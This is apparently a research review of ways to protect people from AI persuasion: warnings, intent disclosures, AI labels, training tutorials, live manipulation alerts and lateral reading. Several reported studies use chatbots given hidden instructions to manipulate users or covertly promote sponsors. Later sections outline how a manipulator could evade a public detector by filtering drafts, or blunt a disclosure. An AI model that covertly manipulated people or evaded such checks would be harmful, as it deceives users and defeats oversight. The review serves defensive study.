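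Regular reminders are the obvious way to keep protection from fading. *Countering the Forgetting of Novel Health Information with 'Social Boosting'* (2025) cites studies in which boosters kept training effective for at least 44 days, but notes that giving them regularly would take substantial resources. Short reminders inside an app would take far fewer resources.

People may stop paying attention to repeated reminders. *Prebunking Design as a Defense Mechanism Against Misinformation Propagation on Social Networks* (2023) is a mathematical study of when a platform should show prebunking messages. It includes a penalty for showing too many, because annoyed users might move to a platform that shows none. That penalty is an assumption, and Maertens and colleagues' experiments included too few boosters to show whether reminders become less effective with repetition.

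Until someone tests this, the best guide is what worked when tried once. Repeating a warning without explanation did little, as did replaying the same video. A fresh explanation and a short test both look more promising, so a reminder could show a new example of manipulation and ask the user what is wrong with it.

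## Warning people that an AI is trying to persuade them

A warning just before a conversation can work well on its own, even though repeating a warning did little to restore the effect of an earlier lesson. In two experiments from 2026, a few sentences about an AI's aims roughly halved the AI's effect on people's political views. Such warnings take seconds to read, and nobody has to predict which arguments or tricks the AI will use. The main worries are that the warnings also make people resist accurate information, and that a persuader can hide its aim or adapt to a listener who has seen a warning.

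### How knowing the intent changes a message

Psychologists use the term "forewarning" for advance notice of a persuasion attempt. McGuire's inoculations also opened with a warning, but they then refuted particular arguments, which forewarning does not do.

The usual explanation of why these warnings work comes from marketing research. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use this knowledge to cope when someone tries to sell them something. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) defines persuasion knowledge as familiarity with common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about what marketers hope to gain from them.

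Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that a coat suits him. He may take this as an honest opinion and a reason to buy. But if he remembers that the assistant earns commission, the remark looks like a sales tactic, and he may start looking for faults in the coat. Lessons on manipulation techniques teach people about such tactics, whereas forewarning tells them the persuader's goal and leaves them to find the faults themselves.

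Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed*, pooled older experiments in which researchers warned people that they were about to receive an argument against their views. In 17 experiments that measured attitudes after the argument, warned people moved towards it less than unwarned people did, by 0.38 standard deviations. The warnings didn't stop persuasion altogether. In seven experiments, warned people still ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the persuader's position than people who received neither the warning nor the argument.

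The content of the warning made little difference. Warnings that mentioned only the intent to persuade reduced the effect by 0.45 standard deviations, those that gave only the topic and the persuader's position by 0.42, and those that gave all three by 0.39. This counts against the theory that people resist mainly because they resent a threat to their freedom, since stating the intent to persuade should then have produced the most resistance.

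The evidence better supports the idea that warnings make people argue back, which takes motivation and attention. Six experiments varied how much the topic mattered to participants, for example by telling students that a new university policy would take effect either soon or years later. Warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the topic mattered and by 0.01 when it didn't. In three experiments, including two of those six, an unrelated task between the warning and the argument eliminated the warning's effect. When researchers instead had people write down their thoughts during that gap, resistance was high, at 0.64 standard deviations.

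Warnings had the opposite effect on people who were still waiting for the argument. In 20 experiments that measured attitudes at that point, warned people had already moved towards the persuader's position by 0.37 standard deviations. Wood and Quinn think that people who expect to lose an argument shift their views a little beforehand so as not to feel gullible. The shift was larger when people expected the argument to come from an expert (0.71), and it largely disappeared if the researchers said the argument had been cancelled. Anyone who surveyed people straight after a warning could therefore wrongly conclude that it had backfired.

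Most of these experiments were small, and those that measured attitudes after the argument had about 95 people on average. The warnings came no more than 15 minutes before a fixed message, so the results provide little evidence about a notice that someone read last week, or about a persuader that can reply.

### A general warning before a political chat

Orchinik and Rand tested a four-sentence warning on people who were about to talk to a chatbot. The warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and can have motives other than giving accurate information. It also said that someone can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

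In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. Persuasion was measured on a 0–100 scale that combined answers to four questions about housing with a choice between two charities, one that fights gentrification and one that promotes denser building. People who had read the warning were persuaded 1.81 points less than those who hadn't.

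In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the shift in opinion by 3.23 points, just short of statistical significance. For another group, the warning also said which answer the AI would argue for, and it reduced the shift by 3.50 points.

The difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance. This agrees with the older research, but it doesn't show that the extra information is useless, because the reported test implies a margin of error of about three points either way, almost as large as the effect of the general warning.

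Across both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut attitude change by 48.1%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. They calculated a percentage for each topic and style of argument, then pooled the percentages. Dividing the pooled cut in points (2.06) by the pooled shift without a warning (8.42) instead gives 24%. This second figure is rough, because the shift without a warning could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 16.3 points, but the difference is a reason not to treat 48.1% as precise. The cut in actual persuasion may also be larger than these percentages suggest, because some of the measured shift probably comes from extreme answers drifting towards the middle, which no warning would prevent.

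### Why an "AI-generated" label failed

In the UK experiment described at the start, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared a warning that the chatbot was trying to persuade people with a label that said it was a machine. All three groups talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
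| No label | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The same label and an intent disclosure | 6.3 |

The label was hard to miss. People saw it on a card for at least ten seconds before the chat, and banners above and below the conversation showed it throughout. Almost 98% remembered it correctly afterwards. The margin of error rules out an effect larger than about two points in either direction.

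The experiment was meant to test Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, a few days after the researchers finished collecting data. Article 50(1) requires providers of chatbots and other AI systems that deal directly with people to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI. It doesn't prescribe a particular design, and a notice that says "you are chatting with an AI" follows its logic without mentioning what the AI is trying to achieve.

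The label failed partly because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. In the unlabelled group, 29.5% of people falsely remembered seeing one.

That explanation is incomplete, because labels have also failed when readers couldn't easily tell who wrote a message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read policy messages that were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human, or unlabeled. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. The labels made no significant difference, although 94.6% of those who saw one believed it. People apparently see little reason to reject an argument just because they know an AI wrote it.

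People sometimes rate AI sources lower when researchers ask about them directly, but this doesn't necessarily make them harder to influence. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human, especially a human expert. In another, participants rated an adviser as less competent once they learned it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice.

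A label could make an AI more persuasive to people who would otherwise think they were talking to a human. In Tomaino's experiments, people argued back less and were persuaded more when they believed their partner was an AI. Labels may still be useful for pictures and posts in a feed, where people often can't tell which ones a machine made.

### What the intent disclosure added

Intent disclosure means telling users what an AI's operators have instructed it to make them believe or do. In the UK experiment, the card said the chatbot's goal was to change the reader's opinion and named the position it would argue for. The card quoted the main part of the chatbot's instructions, including the order not to admit trying to persuade. It also said the chatbot would use facts, data and expert opinions.

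The disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues, according to estimates that combine each issue's own data with the overall average. About a fifth of the people who saw it couldn't correctly recall it afterwards. If it had no effect on them, it reduced persuasion among the others by about 8.6 points.

People also responded much as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. On seven-point scales, those who saw the disclosure were more aware of the persuasion than those who saw only the label (by 0.71 points) and argued back more in their heads (by 0.49). They were not significantly angrier. In the disclosure group, 15.5% openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once in their messages, compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. The researchers asked about counterarguing only after measuring opinions, so they can't show that it caused the resistance.

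The experiment also can't show which part of the disclosure mattered, because everyone in the disclosure group saw all of it. People who didn't see it already leaned towards agreeing that the chatbot was trying to influence them, with an average awareness of about 4.6 out of 7. The disclosure may have mattered more because it made people certain, or because it revealed that the chatbot had orders to hide its aim. An advocate who openly says "I'm here to argue for this policy" has no such orders, and might lose less influence by being honest.

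Campaigns have a reason not to offer such disclosures voluntarily, since people who saw one found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. The plain label had no such effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's rules on political advertising as a better model than Article 50. Those rules require political adverts to be identified as political, to name their sponsors and to explain the main criteria behind any targeting that uses personal data, but they don't cover AI chatbots. Disclosures also depend on the honesty of the companies that write them, so the researchers argue that regulators should make them binding and open to audit.

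### Resisting accurate information

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used language models to pick out 12,681 checkable claims from the UK chatbot's messages and compare them with sources on the web, and 95.7% counted as accurate. The disclosure therefore halved the persuasive effect of a chatbot whose claims were mostly accurate.

That could still be the right response. Suppose a listener thinks a policy is equally likely to be good or bad, and asks an impartial adviser who reports in favour of good policies 80% of the time and bad ones 20%. A favourable report should raise the listener's confidence that the policy is good from 50% to 80%. A chatbot told to support the policy will report favourably either way, so its report alone should leave that confidence at 50%. Individual facts in the report can still be informative, so it would be a mistake to ignore the chatbot completely. Nobody knows whether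 a shift of 6.3 points was too much or too little.

A warning does clearer harm when the AI defends something experts agree on. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT had three exchanges with each person and was instructed to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence.

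The researchers varied what people read before the chat. One group read nothing. Another read a general caution that AI systems may show bias despite efforts to make them balanced. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. The last group read this too, plus facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. They also saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from the party they opposed. All the information about Altman was true, but the researchers selected the facts and photograph to link him to that party.

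| What people read first | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in ChatGPT's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | |
| General caution about bias | | None detectable |
| Claim of bias against their party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same claim, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

Among people who read nothing, 34.4% completely abandoned the misconception, compared with only 22.1% of those who read the strongest claim of bias. In a group of 1,000 people, about 123 more would keep a belief they would otherwise have given up.

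According to a language model that compared the transcripts, these people argued more and wrote more. They were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, and their general trust in AI chatbots fell slightly, by 0.10 standard deviations. Persuasion knowledge seems to have worked in the same way as in the UK experiment, but this time it helped people hold on to a mistaken belief.

The result also shows how a manipulator could misuse a warning. Someone who wants people to keep a false belief can tell them that the AI correcting it belongs to the other side. The evidence for that claim can be true but irrelevant to whether the correction is right, as Altman's donations are to a correction about rent control.

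The general caution failed here, but Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked. The difference is too large for a small sample to explain, because the margin of error for the caution rules out a reduction of more than about 17%, while Orchinik and Rand estimate a 46% reduction for their warning.

The difference in wording may explain the results. The caution described bias as a flaw that developers try to remove, whereas the warning referred to motives, manipulation and one-sided arguments. If people respond to a suggestion of intent, the warning would probably also weaken accurate corrections. But the two experiments also covered different subjects. Orchinik and Rand used contested political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they point out that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. If the subject explains the difference in results, a warning might block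 one-sided advocacy without much weakening accurate corrections.

Orchinik and Rand found that trust in generative AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. They take this as a sign that the warning protected people against political persuasion in particular. But people can keep their general trust in AI and still dismiss a particular chatbot's accurate advice. Orchinik and Rand have not yet made the comparison with an honest chatbot described earlier, which would show whether people do this.

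### Persuaders that respond to the warning or hide

The UK chatbot moved people who saw the disclosure only half as far as it moved the unlabelled group. This is encouraging because the chatbot could adapt to everything people typed. People who saw the disclosure also sent slightly more messages, so the chatbot had more opportunities to answer their objections and gave them about nine factual claims each, compared with eight in the unlabelled group.

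The AI couldn't adapt to the disclosure itself, though, because the researchers didn't tell it which group each person was in. A real company would know what its own disclosure said, and its chatbot could admit in a friendly way that it was trying to persuade, offer a few token arguments for the other side, or suggest that the notice was a legal formality. Even a chatbot that wasn't given the disclosure could often guess its content from what the user writes.

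In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels had little effect, which is some evidence of this. When the labels were visible, the models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign that a book was good or relevant. The researchers suspect a simpler explanation, that people learned from the labels which books had sponsors but didn't come to see the chatbot's recommendations as sales talk. Choosing an e-book may also matter too little to make people argue, which would fit the older finding that warnings fail on topics people don't care about.

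A covert manipulator won't disclose anything, but hiding has a drawback. Salvi and colleagues also told some models to promote the sponsored books without letting users notice.

| How the chatbot treated sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Promoted them, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
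| Promoted them and hid the promotion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Hiding the promotion reduced the seller's success rate by 20.5 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for disclosing it. The researchers tested the last two versions about two weeks after the others, so the comparison isn't perfectly randomised. To hide the promotion, the models tailored their pitch to the reader less often and described the rival books more fully. A seller choosing between these two approaches would sell more by disclosing the promotion.

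The covert campaign in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* also achieved far less than open argument, though partly because the subject seldom came up. The UK chatbot argued openly for its policy without saying that its goal was to persuade, and it still moved people by 12.6 points. Making the slant itself hard to notice seems to weaken persuasion more than leaving the aim unstated.

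General warnings have the advantage of not needing the manipulator's cooperation. A school, a browser maker or an election authority could show one without knowing what any particular chatbot is trying to do. The drawback is that people would see the same warning before talking to honest chatbots.

People would also see the notice very often. In the field experiment on basic income, participants had to hold at least ten conversations a week to earn their payment, so a notice before each one would have appeared at least 80 times in eight weeks. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it. They tested only one conversation per person, as did Orchinik and Rand. A single notice at sign-up avoids the repetition but comes too early. In the older experiments, a short questionnaire and a delay of five to ten minutes removed most of a warning's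 average effect. Longer lessons about language models and alerts during the chat might avoid some of these problems.

### How much stronger a persuader would have to become

Even if people never got used to a warning, a better persuader could make up for it. Suppose a chatbot shifts unwarned people by P points and a warning removes a fixed share r of that shift. Warned people then move by:

P × (1 − r)

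The UK disclosure halved the chatbot's effect (r = 1/2), from 12.6 points (P) to 6.3. A chatbot twice as persuasive would move unwarned people by 25.2 points and warned people by 12.6, which is as far as the original chatbot moved unwarned people. In general, a persuader cancels the warning by becoming 1/(1 − r) times as persuasive.

| Warning | Share of the effect removed | Strength needed to cancel it |
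|---|---|---|
| Intent disclosure in the UK | 50% | 2.0 times |
| Warnings in the US political chats | 48% | 1.9 times |
| Strongest claim of party bias | 28% | 1.4 times |

Some AI persuaders are already almost twice as effective as others. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the best combination of model, training and strategy moved it by an estimated 15.9 points, or 1.9 times as much. The UK chatbot already used the most effective strategy from that research, so doubling its effect again would be harder. But if repetition weakened the disclosure so that it cut persuasion by 25% instead of 50%, a persuader would need to be only a third stronger to cancel it.

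Even a warning cancelled in this sense would halve how far the stronger chatbot moves people, from 25.2 points to 12.6.

The calculation assumes that warnings remove a fixed share of persuasion. If they remove a fixed number of points instead, the stronger chatbot would move warned people by 25.2 − 6.3 = 18.9 points, and the warning would matter less as AI improved. The evidence slightly favours a fixed share. In the UK, the disclosure removed 7.6 points on the issues where the researchers expected the most persuasion and 6.2 on the others, and Orchinik and Rand found that the percentage cut did not vary significantly across topics and styles of argument. However, the gap between 7.6 and 6.2 could be due to chance, and neither experiment compared a weak persuader with a strong one on the same issue.

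## Teaching how language models work and flagging tactics during a chat

A short warning tells people that a chatbot may manipulate them, but not how or when. Some researchers have taught people how language models learn to persuade, and others have built interfaces that flag manipulative replies during the conversation. Unlike the misinformation games described earlier, both methods have been tested with chatbots that respond to what people type.

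### Playing the part of a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMimic, a 15-minute tutorial in which the learner plays a language model going through three stages of training. In pretraining, the learner predicts the next word of a text. In supervised fine-tuning, they answer questions by imitating sample answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they compare two acceptable answers and pick the one that a scoring system rates higher. A score on the screen changes after each choice, and a short note explains the point.

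The LLMimic tutorial teaches persuasion techniques as well as how language models work. Its pretraining examples include stereotypes and manipulative language, which models pick up from human writing. Learners then produce persuasive messages about losing weight, and the last stage shows how models use emotional appeals and personalisation.

Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 274 Americans to LLMimic or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then interacted with one of three AI agents, which tailored their appeals to that person's demographic details. One asked for a donation to Save the Children. Another asked for money for no particular cause and could use any means to get it. The third helped people choose one of five hotels while promoting those marked "Featured". Participants knew that no real money was involved.

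| Agent's aim | Success after the history video | Success after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Money for no cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Promoted hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

Across the three scenarios, the agent's odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) were 42% lower after LLMimic, adjusting for differences between people such as their experience with AI. This result was only just statistically significant (p = .045), and the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 1% to 66%. Without the adjustment, the agent's success rate fell by 11 percentage points, or about a fifth. That fall has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it could be due to chance. No single scenario showed a significant effect.

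It is also unclear which part of the LLMimic tutorial helped. The history video was not interactive and had a different subject, so another interactive lesson that mentioned manipulation might have worked as well. The tutorial raised people's ratings of their own understanding of AI, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. It also did not significantly change how well people thought they could notice or prevent AI influence on their decisions.

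Explaining how a model works may do little by itself. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) had some school students read a text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and reading the text did not reduce this but did make them ignore more of the correct ones. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), however, reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. Neither study tested whether students could resist persuasion.

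### Did the lesson make people more selective?

Ideally, a lesson would help people refuse a swindler without making them refuse a charity. Fan and colleagues see a hint of this among the people who agreed to pay. On average, those who had played LLMimic gave the charity more than the video group did ($71.81 versus $62.54) and gave the solicitor less ($43.18 versus $60.82).

This comparison leaves out everyone who paid nothing, and the lesson may have changed who paid. Suppose one person would have given $100 and another $20, and the lesson makes the second give nothing. The average among payers rises from $60 to $100, although nobody gives more. The comparison is also based on only 11 people in each group who paid the solicitor.

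Counting refusals as $0 avoids the selection problem because it keeps everyone in their randomly assigned groups. Counted this way, the charity received about $50 per person after LLMimic and $47 after the video, while the solicitor received about $11 after LLMimic and $20 after the video. Both differences are in the same direction as before, but they could easily be due to chance.

Fan and colleagues also found that people who had played LLMimic rated the hotel agent as more truthful (6.17 out of 7, compared with 5.31), which they take as a sign of discernment. But the higher rating could just as well be misplaced trust. The survey measured truthfulness by asking whether people had enough information to decide, and when the researchers had a language model label the agent's sentences, it classed 23% as biased information and 15% as appeals to scarcity.

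### Learning by being let down

Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, argues that people become resistant to AI distortion by experiencing AI's failures rather than only hearing about them. In this account, learners start out enthusiastic and accept what the AI tells them. Then it fails in a way that matters to them, for example by inventing a source or praising bad work. Their frustration serves as the threat in McGuire's theory. Finally, they learn when to accept an answer, when to check it and when to ask a human expert.

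The evidence comes mainly from an online programming course with 57 students and an AI voice as co-teacher. One student let the AI design a whole application, which then failed during a live demonstration. Afterwards the student designed the structure alone and used AI only for individual functions. The AI lavishly praised another student's flawed statistical method, and a classmate spotted the error at once. The student who had been praised began asking the AI what was wrong with an approach before asking for its approval.

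These stories show that the process can happen, but not that the course caused it or that an ordinary lesson would have done worse. The course had no comparison group and didn't measure trust before and after. Komissarov says that the idea is untested and that a teacher who believes in it may mostly notice the cases that fit.

The link to McGuire is also fairly loose, because McGuire's students became resistant by reading counterarguments and their refutations, without first being taken in. People learn from failures such as invented sources to catch an AI that gets things wrong, but an AI that picks true facts to suit its sponsor may never make such errors.

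### Marking manipulative replies as they appear

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) built an interface that adds explanations to a chat. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). From then on, a small tag appears under each reply that uses a manipulative tactic. Users can click on the reply to see the phrase highlighted, along with the tactic's name, how it might work on them and the hidden aim it may serve. They can also open a summary of how many replies contained tactics and what a healthier assistant would have done.

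In a test of DISARM, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief, for example by nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk choices. Participants sent seven to ten messages and rated their agreement with the belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Agreement rose by 15.3 points in the ordinary chat and by 3.3 points with DISARM, a reduction of 78%. Orchinik and Rand's brief warnings cut persuasion by roughly half, though on different topics and with a different chatbot.

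The researchers offered people topics on which their agreement and confidence were lowest, so some of the 15.3-point rise may just be extreme answers moving back towards the middle. The 12-point difference between the groups is the better measure of DISARM's effect.

People who saw the tags rated the chatbot as less ethical and its advice as more biased. But they offered no resistance in 40.5% of their messages, argued with the substance in 28.4%, and questioned the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. Those who resisted less tended to shift more, but they may have been easier to persuade anyway.

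The test does not show whether DISARM makes people more discerning, because nobody used it with an honest chatbot. After the researchers revealed the deception, trust in AI assistants in general fell in both groups. This is a concern for Komissarov's proposal too, because people who have been fooled may learn to distrust AI in general rather than when to trust it. Smith and colleagues also tested all the parts of DISARM together, so much of the effect might come from the opening notice and the description of the hidden aim, which amount to a warning and an intent disclosure.

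### Detection errors

In this experiment, the chatbot planned each reply before writing it, choosing at most one tactic and one hidden aim. The interface displayed that plan, and DISARM did not detect anything itself. Smith and colleagues chose this design to measure what disclosure could achieve without a detector's mistakes.

The researchers had also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them and a language model labelled the same 100 replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two researchers scored only 0.35 to 0.49 with each other, and the model scored 0.01 to 0.11 with them. The 78% reduction was therefore achieved with nearly perfect information about the manipulator, which no outside observer would have.

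Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a real detector in AI Watchdog, which produced the alerts that reduced compliance in the experiment described earlier. An animated dog beside the chat barked when a language model classified a reply as one of five kinds of manipulation, including hollow flattery and claims to have human memories. These kinds were cruder than many of DISARM's tactics. Each person saw 28 replies, 10 of which the researchers had scripted to be manipulative. In the group whose alerts reduced compliance, the detector on average missed 1.3 of those 10 and raised 4.1 false alarms among the other 18.

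About a third of the alerts were therefore wrong, even though more than a third of the replies were meant to be manipulative. The table applies the same error rates to chats with less manipulation.

| Share of replies that are manipulative | Alerts per 1,000 replies | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 36%, as in the experiment | 457 | 68% |
| 10% | 291 | 30% |
| 2% | 239 | 7% |

Some of these false alarms may have been real manipulation that the script didn't call for. But when two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, each found manipulation in only 2% of the replies scripted as neutral, while the detector flagged about 23%. In a mostly honest chat, users would see an alert on almost one in four replies and would soon learn that most alerts were false.

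### The burden of alerts

People could dismiss the successful alerts with a click. Another group had to type a response to each alert before continuing, and their compliance was 63.0%, not significantly below the 71.7% of the group without alerts. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the extra thought to help, but writing replies to a dozen interruptions may have used up attention that people needed to judge the advice. With only 30 people per group, the experiment can't establish that the written replies made the alerts less effective.

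The people Smith and colleagues interviewed while designing DISARM also disliked constant demands on their attention. An early version had a panel that listed every tactic in the chat so far, and most of them ignored it. The researchers replaced it with the optional summary and kept only one compulsory notice.

A warning banner that stays on the screen doesn't interrupt the chat, but it may not protect people. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". They trusted the chatbot less, but they were about as sure of being in the right as people who saw no banner, and no more willing to repair the relationship. The margins of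 error don't rule out a small benefit.

The banner named the tactic correctly, but its results differed from DISARM's, perhaps because DISARM pointed to particular phrases, which may make a warning harder to set aside. The chatbots' messages also differed. People have some reason to resist advice that pushes them towards a risky investment, but less reason to resist hearing that they behaved well. The banner did not reduce how understood and cared for they felt.

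### What an adaptive persuader could get round

A detector that reads only the conversation can flag a reply only if its wording is suspicious. In Google DeepMind's policy experiments, even a perfect detector of this kind would have left most replies unflagged when the model had a hidden goal but was not instructed to manipulate.

AI Watchdog uses a model that anyone can download, so a manipulator could also run draft replies through it and send only those it doesn't flag. The detector missed about 13% of the scripted manipulation. If every draft had that chance of passing, the manipulator would need about eight drafts per reply on average, which a language model can produce quickly. The drafts that pass may be less persuasive, as chatbots were when they hid their promotion of e-books, so the detector could still help.

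Tags based on a chatbot's instructions would be harder to evade by rewording its messages. A company that hosts a model for other businesses could in principle read the instructions those businesses give it and produce such tags. A manipulator running its own model would have no reason to produce them.

Someone who has learned that a language model can argue for whatever its operator wants has a reason to be cautious even if they don't recognise the tactic it is using. That reason still applies if the model switches from a scare story to a table of statistics. To overcome that caution, the model would have to change how the person sees the source, perhaps by pretending to be human, or by praising their caution and claiming to have no stake in the matter.

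The lesson is broad, so it doesn't tell people which replies to doubt. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that LLMimic may also weaken beneficial persuasion. They tested people in the same session as the lesson, so people had no time to forget it. Alerts don't rely on memory, but they require software that reads every message. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that this software also persuades users and could identify which of them are easiest to steer. They want it to be independently audited and to run on the user's own device.

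They also suggest combining preparation with light alerts, though no group in their experiment received both. People who read a briefing on the five tactics before the chat flagged about 10% of manipulative replies, compared with 3.7% for people without help, and complied with about 60% of suggestions. Neither rate was significantly different, statistically, from that of people without help.

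## Lateral reading: checking a claim outside the conversation

People have to look outside the conversation to learn which facts a chatbot has left out, and lateral reading is a quick way to do that. But researchers developed it for websites, which have an owner and stay much the same while someone investigates them.

### How a check works

Someone reading laterally leaves a page before reading it closely, finds out who is behind it and compares what independent sources say, then decides whether the page deserves their attention. The name comes from moving sideways across browser tabs instead of down one page.

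In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) describe how a professional fact-checker examined minimumwage.com. An article there argued that the United States would have more expensive food and fewer jobs if it raised wages as Denmark had. The fact-checker spent six seconds on the article, then clicked "About" and learned that the site was a project of the Employment Policies Institute. She opened the institute's site in a new tab, read that it was a non-profit research organisation, and called this "profoundly not helpful".

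About half a minute into the task, she searched for the institute's name. She skipped the first four results and chose an entry on SourceWatch, a reference site. The entry described the institute as a front group created by a public relations firm. To confirm this, she followed a citation to a National Public Radio story and searched its text for the institute's name. A New York Times reporter had visited the institute and found no sign that it had an office or employees of its own. The firm, Berman and Company, lobbies for restaurants and hotels. The check took a little over two minutes.

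She didn't check any facts about Denmark. The method is fast because what a reader learns about a site's owner applies to everything on the site. Knowing the owner gives the reader a reason to look for evidence from the other side, but it doesn't settle whether the article is right, because lobbyists can publish accurate figures.

### Fact-checkers, historians and students

Wineburg and McGrew gave the same tasks to 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 first-year Stanford students. In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. One, the American Academy of Pediatrics, has 64,000 members. The other, the American College of Pediatricians, has a few hundred and broke away from the Academy because it opposed adoption by same-sex couples.

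| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for assessing the College's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Average score for minimumwage.com, before any hint (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Share who traced minimumwage.com to Berman or his firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time taken by those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

Every fact-checker considered the Academy more reliable, while 60% of the students chose the College. Seven historians commented on the references at the end of the College's article, and several said the references made them trust it. Students liked the article's layout and lack of adverts. Anyone can give a page these features, and a chatbot can produce a tidy answer with references in seconds.

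The fact-checkers' advantage might come partly from experience, since they work online for a living. But two of the historians also left the pages quickly and looked elsewhere, and both recognised the College's ideological stance, which most of their colleagues missed. The scoring for minimumwage.com also favoured lateral reading, because participants earned points for identifying the sponsor, not for judging the argument about wages.

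### Teaching it in classrooms

The researchers turned the fact-checkers' habits into a school curriculum called Civic Online Reasoning. For *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues trained high school teachers in an urban district to give six one-hour lessons over three months in a compulsory government course. Students who took the lessons became significantly better at judging the credibility of online material. *Lateral reading* (2021) reports that college students also learned the method in an online course without live classes.

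Six hours of lessons is a large commitment compared with a 15-minute game or a 90-second video, and the lessons don't always work. Researchers in northern Italy gave 2,288 high school students one of three lessons, on Civic Online Reasoning, inoculation or cognitive biases. The students then judged real Instagram posts about science and pseudoscience on their phones. None of the lessons significantly improved their ability to tell accurate posts from inaccurate ones. The Civic Online Reasoning lesson did encourage lateral reading, which was associated with better accuracy, so part of the difficulty may be getting students to use the method.

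### When searching increases belief in false news

The main evidence against telling people to look things up comes from *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023). In five experiments, Americans judged whether recent news articles were true, with or without encouragement to search online first. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the right answer.

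The table shows, in percentage points, how searching changed the share of articles that people rated as true. In experiments 1 and 5, the researchers compared separate groups. In the others, people rated an article, searched, and then rated it again.

| Experiment | Articles | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 48 hours old | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Up to 48 hours old | +7.1 | +2.1, not significant |
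| 3 | Three to six months old | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | About COVID-19, up to 72 hours old | +6.7 | +3.0, not significant |
| 5 | Up to 72 hours old | +10.7 | +15.0 |

In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated a false article as false changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had believed a false article changed to "false". Waiting didn't help either, even though fact-checkers had months to publish corrections before the third experiment.

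Searching also increased belief in true articles, so it seems to have made people more trusting rather than worse at telling true from false. That could be useful, since people tend to doubt true news too much. If a tenth of the articles were false, then based on the first experiment's figures, searching would lead people to accept about 65 more true articles and 6 more false ones for every 1,000 articles. But people are more likely to look up stories that seem doubtful, and more of those will be false. Based on the second experiment's figures, searching would cause more mistakes than it prevented once about 23% of the articles were false.

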